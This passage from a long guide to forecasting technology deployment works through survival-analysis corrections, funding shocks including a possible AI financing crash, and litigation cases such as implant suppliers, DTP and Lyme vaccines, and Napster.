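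If a forecaster knows when each case started, the Kaplan-Meier method gives a better correction. For each period, it calculates the chance that a case undeployed at the start is still undeployed at the end, using only cases observed for that long. It then multiplies these chances together. Suppose developers demonstrated 50 prototypes ten years ago and another 50 five years ago. Ten from each group reached deployment within five years, and ten more from the older group did so in the next five. The simple count is 30 of 100, or 30%. But 80 of the 100 prototypes were still undeployed after five years, and 30 of the 40 older ones in that group were still undeployed after ten. The chance of remaining undeployed for ten years is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the ten-year deployment rate is 40%. This assumes that the newer prototypes will follow the same path as the older ones.

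### Estimating the never-rate

Of the 60% still waiting after ten years, some will reach deployment later and some never will. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who have not relapsed, since some are cured and others will relapse after the study ends. They often use a mixture model that goes back to Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952). Applied to technologies, it is:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

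S(t) is the share of all the technologies that have not reached deployment after t years, and π is the never-rate. S₀(t) is the share still waiting among only those that will reach deployment eventually. A forecaster can observe S(t) but has to assume or estimate S₀(t), and can then solve for the never-rate:

π = (S(t) − S₀(t)) / (1 − S₀(t))

If 40 of 100 prototypes reached deployment by year 10, S(10) = 0.6. A simple assumption is that adoption lags are exponential, meaning that a technology that will eventually succeed has the same chance of deployment in each year it waits. With a median lag of m years, S₀(t) = 2^(−t/m). If the median is ten years, half of the eventual successes are still waiting at year 10, and π = (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 20%. If the median is three years, only about 10% are still waiting, and π = (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 56%.

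| Assumed median lag | Never-rate | Deployed by year 20 | Chance that a prototype still waiting at year 10 reaches deployment by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 56% | 44 of 100 | 7% |
| 10 years | 20% | 60 of 100 | 33% |
| 13.6 years | 0% | 64 of 100 | 40% |

The same 40 deployments are therefore consistent with a never-rate from zero to nearly 60%. The last column matters more than the never-rate for most forecasts, because the usual question is whether something will happen by a given date. The values in that column also vary widely, from 7% to 40%.

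The dates of the 40 deployments help a little. About 30 of them should have happened by year 5 if the median delay is three years, and about 23 if it is ten. But a median of 13.6 years would also give about 23, so a count of 100 prototypes could hardly distinguish a never-rate of 20%, which goes with the ten-year median, from a rate of zero, which goes with 13.6 years.

Only longer follow-up can settle this. According to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026), a reliable estimate requires observation until S₀(t), the share of eventual deployments still to come at time t, is close to zero. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) similarly requires follow-up to continue past the time by which every case that could have the event would have had it. If lags are exponential, S₀(t) falls below 5% after about 4.3 times the median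 lag, which is 13 years for a median of three years and 43 years for a median of ten.

If follow-up is long enough, the final level of the Kaplan-Meier curve for deployment is a good estimate of the never-rate, as *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* notes. But people who judge by eye whether follow-up has been long enough often overestimate the share that will never have the event, according to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024). A flat stretch in the curve may only mean that few old cases remain under observation. For technologies, it may also mean that a recession or a funding cut has delayed everyone.

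### How long adoption has taken

The choice of median matters so much that it should be based on measured lags if possible. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross et al., 2018) found that energy technologies took between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use.

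These lags are too long to use directly as the time from demonstration to deployment. They start at invention, often well before a convincing demonstration. The energy figures end at widespread use, and the 45-year average includes countries that adopted a technology long after its first users elsewhere. Both studies cover technologies that succeeded, which fits S₀(t) because it describes only eventual successes. However, they can't yet include recent technologies that still have a long lag ahead, so the measured lags for recent technologies will tend to be too short.

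The lag between prototype and production varies widely even within one organization. One Defense Innovation Unit air defence system went from prototype award to production contract in 364 days. Saildrone, a maker of uncrewed boats for monitoring the sea, got its prototype contract in 2016 but no production agreement until fiscal 2022. For the Navy's underwater drone, the lag was about four years after the prototype was finished. A median of a few years is plausible for this kind of project but would be far too short for power stations or rockets.

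Some technologies have found a use after almost everyone would have counted them as failures. William Grove demonstrated the fuel cell around 1839, but it had no major practical use until NASA flew fuel cells on its Gemini spacecraft in 1965. The gridded ion thruster, which pushes a spacecraft by accelerating charged gas through electrified grids, worked in space in 1964, and commercial satellites began to use it in 1997. In both cases, a new kind of customer appeared whose needs the technology suited. These examples do not show that such late uses are common, but they are a reason to avoid a never-rate of 100% for any class of working technologies.

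### Several developers of one technology

A project can fail even though another developer gets the same technology deployed. The Navy got its underwater drone although only one of the two prototypes had led to a contract. A forecaster who has a rate for single projects, but wants to predict whether the technology will be deployed, needs to correct the rate for the number of developers.

Suppose four companies have each demonstrated the same capability, and each has a 50% chance of deploying it by a given date. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%.

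Companies in the same field are rarely independent, though. A ban, a credit crisis or the loss of a shared supplier could stop all four, and the 50% failure rate for each company already includes this common cause. If the common cause has a probability of 20%, the calculation is as follows:

1. Let q be a company's chance of failing for its own reasons when the common cause does not occur. Its total chance of failing is 0.2 + 0.8q = 0.5, so q = 0.375.
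2. The chance that all four fail is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴, or about 0.216.
3. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.216, or about 78%.

Adding more companies would raise the chance of deployment very little. With ten companies it is 80%, and it can never go higher, because the common cause stops every company in one case out of five. The probability of the common cause therefore matters more than the exact number of companies. With four companies, the chance of deployment is 86% if the common cause has a probability of 10%, and 60% if it has a probability of 40%.

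To estimate this probability, a forecaster can ask what the developers share. The military organizations that work with the Defense Innovation Unit supply more than 90% of the money for its prototypes, so a budget cut at one of them could stop every company on a project. The American developers of the nuclear thermal rocket all depended on the federal government, which stopped them all in 1973. Four companies with separate investors, suppliers and customers in different countries have less in common, although a war or a worldwide financial crisis could still affect them all.

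Competition for a single contract has the opposite effect. If the military will certainly buy from exactly one of three companies, and each has a one-in-three chance, the formula for independent developers gives a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, when the true chance is 100%.

The correction also goes wrong if the original rate is already for technologies. The unit's 56% is a rate for projects, many of which had several companies, so raising it for the number of companies on a project would count those companies twice. The calculation also applies only to whether anyone will deploy a technology. If the question is whether every developer will adopt a safety technique, having more developers makes success less likely.

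### Missing failures

All these corrections assume that the list of cases is complete, which it usually is not. Companies announce their launches but rarely the projects they drop. The Defense Innovation Unit's report for fiscal 2022 has a section on the 17 prototypes that moved to production that year, with the companies and contracts. Its table of contents shows no such section for prototypes that ended without a contract. Anyone reconstructing the programme from documents like this would find nearly all the successes and few of the failures.

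The size of the error depends on how much more often records survive for successes than for failures. Suppose half of 100 working technologies reached deployment, and records survive for 90% of the successes but 30% of the failures. A researcher would find 45 successes and 15 failures, and calculate a deployment rate of 75% instead of 50%. The researcher could correct this by dividing each count by the share of its records that survived, but those shares are normally guesses. It is safer to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as a register of grants or contracts, and trace every case on it.

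Lists of famous flops have the opposite bias. They leave out the technologies that worked and went into use, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The failures they include are also unusual, since a flop generally becomes famous because someone spent a lot of money on it or promised too much. The lists are still useful for finding out what can stop a technology.

The people who run a programme also affect its rate by choosing what enters it. Mike Madsen, then the unit's director of strategic engagement, told Federal News Network in 2019 that a unit whose projects all succeeded would not be taking enough risk. The unit later became more selective. According to Beck, every project must now have a "pathway to scale", meaning a military partner that could credibly put the technology to wide use. The policy is sensible, but it may raise the rate without making any given prototype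 more likely to succeed. A forecaster should therefore not apply the 56% rate to prototypes without such a partner.

### Signs that a rate is unusable

A forecaster should not use a quoted rate, at least without repairing it, if any of these is true:

- The source gives a percentage but not the two counts behind it, or gives counts that could not produce that percentage.
- The source does not define success, or defines it as a contract, licence or launch when the question is about use.
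- The rate is for companies or agreements and the question is about a technology, or the reverse.
- The source gives no closing date, or many of its cases are younger than the usual adoption lag.
- Undecided cases count as failures, or have disappeared from the total without explanation.
- The source uses the word "never" after a follow-up of only a few years.
- Someone compiled the list after the outcomes were known, from publicity or from memory.
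- The definition of success, or the way of choosing projects, changed during the period.

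## Why projects stop: recorded reasons, cost and loss of funding

Even a well-corrected rate averages over projects that stopped for different reasons. A forecaster who knows those reasons can check whether they apply to a new technology and adjust the estimate. But researchers have rarely recorded the reasons for a whole sample, and the people they ask don't always know why a project stopped.

### Reasons that inventors give

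Walsh and colleagues, whose survey found 55% of triadic patents in commercial use, also asked inventors why the rest were unused. Four to seven years after the patent applications, inventors gave reasons for 625 unused patents and could select more than one reason for each.

| Reason for non-use | Share of unused patents |
|---|---|
| Still exploring the commercial possibilities | 48% |
| Blocking other firms | 35% |
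| Technology or market changed, which reduced the invention's value | 30% |
| Preventing rivals from inventing around another patent | 24% |
| Line of business downsized | 21% |
| In use only as a research tool | 18% |
| No technology yet to apply the invention | 13% |
| Complementary technology delayed | 10% |
| No interest from potential licensees | 9% |
| New line of business failed | 8% |
| Low technical level | 7% |
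| No capital to start a new firm | 6% |

Inventors ticked about 2.3 reasons per patent, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. Nearly half of the patents were at least partly undecided cases, because their owners were still looking for a use. Apart from blocking, which is a use of the patent rather than an obstacle to the technology, the most common reasons were a change in the technology or market and a shrinking line of business.

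Lack of capital looks rare at 6%, but that answer covered only capital for starting a new firm, and about 80% of the patents came from companies with at least 500 employees. An inventor whose large company stopped paying for a project would more likely tick "line of business downsized". The 6% is therefore probably too low for start-ups.

The list doesn't include litigation or the cost of making the product, so the survey can't show how common they are. The Sumitomo study does cover production cost, which accounts for about one in six of the projects that failed there before a business unit took them over. Some of the failures with market causes may also have been products that customers found too expensive.

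Money is a more common obstacle for universities and public research organisations. In a survey by the European Patent Office (EPO), two thirds of these organisations' inventions were not yet in commercial use. The main reasons were that the invention was still in development (63%) and that nobody had identified a commercial opportunity (55%), followed by failure to find a partner (38%) and lack of resources (25%). Companies' reasons for ending drug programmes are less useful here, because most of those drugs never became working technologies.

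### How far to trust a stated reason

Walsh and colleagues also asked inventors how important various motives had been when they made the invention. Owners went on to use 60% of the patents with a strong commercial motive and 59% of those with a strong pre-emptive motive, meaning a wish to keep rivals out or to protect their own freedom to operate. Many patents had both motives, which explains some of the similarity. But the inventors answered after they knew whether the patents had been used, so their remembered motives probably fit the outcomes too well. Stated intentions may therefore be an even worse guide to use than these figures suggest.

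The choice of respondents can also hide a cause. EPO's *Patent commercialisation scoreboard* (2019) covers the difficulties that small European companies had in exploiting inventions with partners. Among companies that already had a partner, lack of interest from potential partners was a major challenge for only 13% of the inventions, far below the 38% of universities and research organisations that failed to find a partner. The 13% figure excludes companies that had found nobody interested.

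Loss of funding is the hardest reason to interpret, since almost every cancelled project loses its funding in the end. DARPA stopped paying for the DRACO nuclear rocket mainly because launches had become cheap, so listing "funding" as the reason would hide the main cause. One test is whether the project would have continued if money had been plentiful. DRACO might well have stopped anyway, whereas a project that stopped in a credit crisis, along with everything else in its sector, probably would have continued.

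Coded reasons seem best used as a checklist of obstacles. The 6% and 21% figures are not the probabilities that lack of capital or downsizing will stop a particular project.

### Carbon capture: a working technology that failed at scale

Carbon capture and storage is the best-documented case of a technology that works but often fails when built at full size. Equipment separates carbon dioxide from other gases, and a pipeline carries it to underground storage or to an oil field, where injecting it helps bring up more oil. Gas processing plants have captured carbon dioxide commercially since the 1970s. In the 2000s, American companies and the US government put tens of billions of dollars into extending the technology to power plants and factories, and most of the projects failed.

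The failure rate readers are most likely to see for carbon capture projects is 80%. UC San Diego's press release *Why Commercialization of Carbon Capture and Sequestration has Failed* (2021) gives this figure for projects in general, then describes a study of 39 American projects. The study itself, *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues, 2020), reports that developers built 20 of the 39, so 49% failed. Readers of the press release could easily conclude that 80% of the 39 failed. The study left out 12 other American projects because they were too poorly documented, but even if all 12 failed, the American rate would be 61%. Worldwide, developers had ended or indefinitely shelved more than 100 of 149 projects, or at least 67%.

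Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, report a failure rate of 88% for 1972 to 2018. This is a share of planned capacity, so large projects count for more than small ones. Suppose developers plan five plants that would each capture 1 megatonne (a million tonnes) a year and five that would each capture 4, but complete only three of the small ones. The failure rate is then 70% by number of projects and 88% by capacity. The paper's supplement shows that its list of projects is better than most, because the researchers used annual reports and databases from the years when the projects were still plans. They were therefore less likely to miss projects that later disappeared.

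Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) measured the effect of size in 263 projects from 1995 to 2018, using a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a project still under way will stop in the next period. Each additional megatonne of yearly capacity raised this risk by nearly 50%. In standard hazard models such effects multiply, so a 3-megatonne project would have about 1.5² = 2.25 times the risk of a 1-megatonne project. If the smaller project has a 50% chance of surviving to completion, the larger one has a chance of 0.5^2.25, or about 21%. Wang and colleagues count projects put on hold as failures, though some may resume.

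To find out what else separated the successes from the failures, Abdulla and colleagues scored the 39 projects on 12 attributes, including cost, public opposition and regulatory difficulty. They then built two statistical models of the outcomes and asked 14 experts to weigh the same attributes. Three attributes mattered in both models and in the experts' judgment:

- Capital cost. Of the 14 projects with the largest original budgets, developers abandoned 13. The fourteenth, Southern Company's Kemper plant, became an ordinary natural gas plant without carbon capture.
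- Technological readiness. Natural gas processing, which uses mature separation equipment, had the highest success rate. Worldwide, more than 70% of the proposed gas processing projects are in operation, while developers never built close to 90% of the capacity proposed for power plants.
- Credible revenue. Eleven of the 15 successful industrial projects had arranged to sell their carbon dioxide to oil producers.

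The experts' rankings of other causes differed from the results of the statistical models. Regulatory challenges rank fourth in importance in both models but seventh among the experts. The experts ranked the burden of disposing of the carbon dioxide fourth, but it has no significant effect in the models. They explained that much of the disposal work, such as surveying the geology of a storage site, leaves little trace in public documents. A forecaster would miss that obstacle by relying only on documents and might underrate permits and lawsuits by relying only on experts.

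The experts also rank the credibility of government incentives highest among the 12 attributes. Nine of the 14 worked in industry or for organisations that support it, which may have influenced this view. In one of the statistical models, successful projects relied less on incentives than failed ones. Governments gave incentives mainly to large flagship projects that were already likely to fail, so this doesn't show that incentives do harm. The same projects promised the most jobs, and promises of jobs were also associated with failure. With only 39 projects and 12 overlapping attributes, the models cannot fully separate these effects.

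Kazlou and colleagues use past failure rates to forecast how much carbon dioxide the world will be able to capture in 2030. They start from the plans developers had announced by 2022. When they wrote, capacity was about 40 million tonnes a year.

| Assumed failure rate | Where the rate comes from | Capacity in 2030, gigatonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | All carbon capture plans from 1972 to 2018 | 0.07 |
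| 76% | Past rates for each type of plant, applied to the current mix of plans | 0.11 |
| 45% | Early nuclear power plans in the United States | 0.20 |
| 0% | Developers complete every plan | 0.34 |

The forecast ranges from 0.07 to 0.20 gigatonnes, depending on the reference class. The 76% failure rate seems the best starting point because it allows for the smaller share of power plants in the current plans. An industry forecast in Modern Power Systems' *The turning point for CCS has arrived* is more optimistic, with capacity quadrupling by 2030. Growth from 0.04 to 0.16 gigatonnes would require a failure rate of about 60%.

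Capacity grows in all these forecasts, even when most projects fail, so the project failure rate does not show whether anyone will use carbon capture. A forecast for carbon capture at power plants should use the failure rate for those projects, which is over 90%.

### How a shortage of capital stops sound projects

A capital shock, a sudden fall in the funding available to a whole sector, can stop a project even when its technology and customers have not changed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain this through financing risk, the danger that later investors will have no money when a start-up needs its next round. Investors usually fund new companies in stages so that they can stop after a bad result. If they expect a shortage, they have to provide more money at the start, which makes the option to stop early less valuable.

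Suppose two start-ups each need $10 million for a first test and, if it succeeds, another $40 million to build a product.

| | Novel project | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test succeeds | 20% | 80% |
| Value of the finished product | $200 million | $75 million |
| Expected profit if later money is certain | $22 million | $18 million |
| Expected profit if the investor pays everything at the start | −$10 million | $10 million |

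If later funding is certain, the investor pays the $40 million only after a successful test. The novel project's expected profit is then 0.2 × (200 − 40) − 10 = $22 million, and it is the better investment. If the investor has to commit all $50 million at the start, the novel project's expected profit is 0.2 × 200 − 50 = −$10 million, while the safer project still makes money. The investor could also pay for the novel project's test without securing later funding, but this loses money on average if the chance of getting that funding is below about 31%.

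Venture capital data fit this account. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found that start-ups first funded in hot markets, when capital was abundant, were more likely to go bankrupt. But among the start-ups that went public, those first funded in hot markets had higher first-day valuations, more patents, and more citations to those patents. We would not expect the survivors to be better if investors had simply lowered their standards in a boom. The high valuations could partly reflect enthusiasm among stock market investors, so the patents are stronger evidence. The pattern was clearest among the most experienced venture investors.

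*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews research on how booms and busts can change which companies get funded, regardless of the quality of the opportunities. Forecasters should therefore note when the companies in a reference class were funded. The failure rate of companies funded in a boom is probably too high an estimate for a cautious project funded in a lean year. For a novel technology that still needs several funding rounds, the risk of a funding shortage before the last round may matter more than the technical risk.

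### Technologies that outlive their funding

Iridium, a satellite telephone company backed by Motorola, spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites. It opened for business in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, with far too few customers to repay its debts. New owners bought the network for about $25 million, and the US Defense Department became a major customer. The satellites stayed in use until a new generation began to replace them in 2017. The new owners could keep the network going on revenue that could never have repaid $5 billion, because they had to cover only the running costs and a small purchase price.

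Kemper's carbon capture did not survive in this way, although its developers had also spent billions. The plant was meant to turn coal into gas, remove the carbon dioxide and burn the remaining gas. Running this equipment cost more than buying natural gas, so writing off the construction cost would not have made it worth running. The nuclear thermal rocket was in an even weaker position when its funding ended in 1973, because it had no finished flight engine and no paying customer. A forecaster judging whether a technology will outlast its owner can ask how much of the expensive work is complete and whether revenue would cover the running costs alone.

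Research can restart after a long gap, as AI research has done twice. The British government cut its support after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and DARPA also reduced its funding in the 1970s. In the late 1980s, the market collapsed for Lisp machines, computers designed to run AI programs, and DARPA cut its spending again. People now call these periods AI winters.

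Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the speech recognition system Harpy with DARPA funding, and by 1976 it could recognise connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. DARPA then ended the programme and did not return to large-scale speech research until the mid-1980s. Dictation software that worked at a natural speaking pace reached ordinary buyers only in the 1990s. The lack of funding explains only part of this delay, since the computers of the 1970s were also far too slow. Lisp machines, by contrast, never came back, because ordinary workstations could run the same programs more cheaply.

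A capital shock should therefore mainly lengthen the expected adoption lag in a forecast. It should raise the estimated chance that the technology is never deployed only if a cheaper alternative is likely to take its place before funding returns, or if the skills and equipment would be lost, as happened with the nuclear rocket.

### What a crash would do to AI

AI companies now rely heavily on borrowed money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to another. Circular financing usually means that a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. If the customer gets into trouble, the supplier may lose both its investment and its sales.

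The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings. Together, hyperscalers, chip makers and data-centre operators are borrowing more than the British government, and the Bank expects them to need more financing in 2027.

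EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives a much larger figure, slightly over $4 trillion, which covers existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans. Some of these would cost the companies money only if something else went wrong, so the figure is not comparable with a year's bond sales. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

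These figures show how much a crash could affect, but not how likely one is. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models how a crash could happen. In the model, investment rises when supply meets demand, but the investment adds supply, which then uses up the demand that attracted it. Too much investment leads to a series of booms and busts. The model reproduces such cycles in sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, but it does not give a date or probability for an AI crash. Forecasters have to estimate that probability separately. They also have to treat a crash as a common cause of failure across projects, because AI developers share lenders and chip suppliers and sometimes invest in one another.

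A crash would first stop new data centres and larger training runs, which developers must pay for long before they earn anything from them. A trained model, like Iridium's satellites after the bankruptcy, is already paid for and can stay in service as long as customers cover the cost of running it. If the developer fails, a buyer can take over the model. Finished data centres would probably also be sold at low prices, which would make models cheaper to run. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it, can keep using it whatever happens to the developer.

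A crash could still disrupt the use of AI. Some companies may be selling access for less than it costs them, and after a crash they would have to raise prices or withdraw free services. Customers could lose access while a bankruptcy court decided who owned a model. Businesses short of money might also delay integrating AI into their operations, even if the models were cheap. A crash is likely to slow adoption somewhat, though much less than it would slow the building of larger models.

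The forecast should reflect this difference. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a crash before the closing date at 20%, and the chance of release if there is no crash at 80%. For a capability that a finished model has already demonstrated, the chance of release after a crash might still be 70%, making the overall forecast 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 78%. If the release depends on a much larger, still unfunded training run, the chance after a crash might be only 30%, and the forecast falls to 70%. The risk of a crash therefore lowers the forecast by two percentage points in the first case and ten in the second. The gap should narrow with a later closing date, because funding would have more time to recover.

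## Litigation and liability

Lawsuits can stop a technology that works and has both funding and customers. The best evidence comes from individual cases and a few studies of how companies react to legal risk. In each case, a forecaster should ask whether legal action ended the technology itself or only one company or design, because a technology can continue after its first maker and design are gone.

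### Four ways a lawsuit can stop a technology

A judge can issue an injunction ordering a company to stop making or selling something. An injunction can close a popular service within months, but it normally binds only the companies in the case.

Damages can also bankrupt the maker. Vitek, then the leading American producer of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy in June 1990 as it faced many lawsuits over implants that had broken up inside patients. Competitors with a different design can survive when a maker fails this way, and a buyer can sometimes take over the bankrupt company's products.

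Legal risk spreads further when suppliers or insurers withdraw because they fear being sued. A company that nobody has sued may then lose an essential material or insurance policy.

A patent dispute can block every maker at once if the owner of an essential patent refuses to license it, or if several owners hold patents that any product would need. Early American aviation is the usual example, though a doubtful one. The Wright brothers sued Glenn Curtiss, a rival aircraft maker, in 1909, and the industry's patent disputes ended only in 1917, when manufacturers pooled their patents under wartime pressure from the government. *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) disputes that the patents held the industry back. Patents normally expire 20 years after filing, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American patent owners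 who win in court no longer get an injunction almost automatically. A patent dispute is therefore more likely to delay a technology, or make it more expensive, than to end it.

### When suppliers withdrew from medical implants

After Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from selling it. The 651 lawsuits involved 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Over the same period, patients sued the suppliers of silicone for breast implants, and Dow Corning, a leading maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

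DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers used many of the same materials, so they lost suppliers because of lawsuits over jaw and breast implants.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on invention. They compared US patents for implants with those for other medical devices, all applied for between 1985 and 1995. Anything that affected all medical devices, such as a change in hospital budgets, should appear in both groups, so the difference isolates what happened to implants. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could themselves have discouraged inventors.

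After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The fall began immediately and grew as more suppliers left. Implant makers' growing fear of being sued themselves, or patients' growing wariness of implants, could also explain the fall. However, patenting by American companies fell even relative to patenting by foreign companies, which faced these problems too but could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Regulators' approvals of implants also declined relative to other devices, so the damage extended beyond early ideas.

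The economists' model shows why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, other makers' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the material costs almost nothing to produce. If each unit sold brings an expected legal cost of *l*, the supplier's profit at price *p* is:

(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*)

The supplier's best price is (1 + *l*)/2, at which a share (1 − *l*)/2 of the makers buy. With no legal risk, the price is 0.5 and half of them buy. With a legal cost of 0.5, the price is 0.75 and a quarter buy. Once the legal cost reaches 1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its revenue from jaw implants. It had little to lose by leaving, because implants were a tiny part of the polymer market. Galasso and Luo found no fall in patenting of the polymers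 themselves.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not design or make the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, more than a decade after the suppliers began to leave. It never rose above its normal level to make up for the earlier decline, which suggests that some inventions were lost rather than postponed. The 36% is a fall in new invention, so a forecaster should not use it as the chance that a given working implant would be withdrawn.

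### Moderate legal risk can encourage innovation

Most companies face much less legal risk than DuPont did, and liability may even encourage innovation among them. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers' spending on liability insurance with their R&D. At low to moderate levels of expected liability, companies with higher liability costs did more R&D and introduced more products, but at very high levels the relationship reversed. For the average company in the sample, liability costs raised R&D intensity by 15%.

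One reason is that companies invest in safer products when accidents cost them more. But the comparison is between companies at a single point in time, and inventive companies may attract more claims simply because their products are new. In later work that is less open to this objection, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, presumably because doctors there had less reason to buy safer devices. Liability doesn't always favour safety, though, since fear of lawsuits discouraged manufacturers from adopting table-saw brakes and safer cigarettes.

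In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo linked lawsuits to product launches by leading device companies. Companies, including those that were not defendants, introduced fewer new products in categories where plaintiffs had sued. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies did not patent less. This pattern is milder than the one in implants, probably because the suits did not drive away a supplier shared by many kinds of device. A forecaster who learns of a lawsuit should therefore find out whether it threatens something the whole industry depends on.

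### Childhood vaccines and the law of 1986

In the early 1980s many American parents came to believe that DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), could cause brain damage. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), plaintiffs filed nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but were filing more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

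Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People who believe a covered vaccine has injured them must apply to a compensation programme before they can sue. The programme, funded by a tax on each dose, pays without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault. Applicants can reject its decision and sue, but the Act limits what they can sue for. DTP stayed on the market until newer pertussis vaccines with fewer side effects replaced it in the 1990s.

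Lawsuits had driven two manufacturers out of the market, but the vaccine was still available. No one can know whether Lederle would also have left without the Act. Even if it had, the government would have had strong reasons to step in, since states required children to be vaccinated before starting school. Governments are more likely to rescue a technology they depend on in this way than a consumer product. The rescue also took time, as the programme did not begin accepting claims until 1988.

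### LYMErix

LYMErix, a vaccine against Lyme disease, had no such protection. In a trial with 10,936 participants, 16 people in the vaccine group and 66 in the placebo group caught the disease, for an efficacy of 76%. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed LYMErix in December 1998, and the manufacturer had withdrawn it by February 2002.

*Lessons Unlearned* (Nagra, Biddle and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem partly to a June 1999 recommendation by the government's vaccine advisers, who said only that people at significant risk should consider LYMErix. Without a routine recommendation, the vaccine did not enter the compensation programme, so anyone who blamed it for an injury could go directly to court. A 1998 laboratory study had raised the possibility that the vaccine's active protein could trigger arthritis in people with certain genes. In December 1999 lawyers filed a class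 action on behalf of about 400 people who attributed their arthritis to the vaccine.

The evidence did not support claims that the vaccine caused arthritis. By July 2000, doctors and patients had reported 59 cases of arthritis after about 1.4 million distributed doses. More than 2,000 cases would be expected in a population of that size without any vaccine. Such reports are voluntary and miss many cases, but FDA advisers reviewed the data in January 2001 and found no causal link, and a later study of vaccinated patients with arthritis also suggested there was none.

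Accounts differ on what ended LYMErix. The company cited poor sales. *The Rise and Fall of the Lyme Disease Vaccines* (Aronowitz, 2012) describes much lower use than expected and includes side effects and imperfect protection among the vaccine's drawbacks. Allen Steere, who led the main trial, gives lawsuits more weight, saying in CTV News' *Whatever happened to the Lyme disease vaccine* that the manufacturer was "overwhelmed by the threat of class action lawsuits". A plaintiffs' lawyer takes credit for the withdrawal in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Controversy over defunct Lyme vaccine continues* (2013).

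Weak demand seems to have been a larger cause of the Lyme vaccine's withdrawal than the lawsuits. No court ordered the withdrawal, and the 2003 settlement came afterwards. According to Nautilus' *Why We Don't Have a Lyme Disease Vaccine*, the settlement cost about $1 million in legal fees, which is very little for a large drug company. Nagra and colleagues report that it paid nothing for injuries, although the plaintiffs' lawyer says that hundreds of people later received significant compensation. But the two causes are hard to separate, because publicity about the lawsuits must have put some people off the vaccine. A related vaccine for dogs sold very well, but it had neither the lawsuits nor the same safety fears, so its success does not show which cause mattered more.

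The damage seems to have gone beyond one product. A second company's vaccine, ImuLyme, had an efficacy of about 92% in its own large trial, but the company never applied for approval. Nagra and colleagues attribute this to the same laboratory findings and the worsening commercial climate. Doubts about the protein that both vaccines used helped stop them both, so a forecast that counted the two demonstrated vaccines as independent chances of success would have been far too optimistic.

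The technology was delayed by decades but may still reach deployment. Pfizer and Valneva have developed a vaccine based on the same protein, without the section that caused concern. The European regulator accepted their application for review in August 2026, as Everson (2026) reports in *Pfizer and Valneva’s application for Lyme disease vaccine candidate validated by EMA*. There was still no approved Lyme vaccine for people at that point. In the United States, the new vaccine would also need a routine recommendation to enter the compensation programme.

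### Napster

Napster, released in 1999, let people search for music on each other's computers and copy it for free. Record companies sued in December 1999. In July 2000 a judge ordered Napster to stop users from sharing the companies' songs, but an appeals court suspended the order two days later. The appeals court upheld most of the judge's reasoning in February 2001, and the judge issued a narrower injunction in March. Napster shut down its network that July and filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

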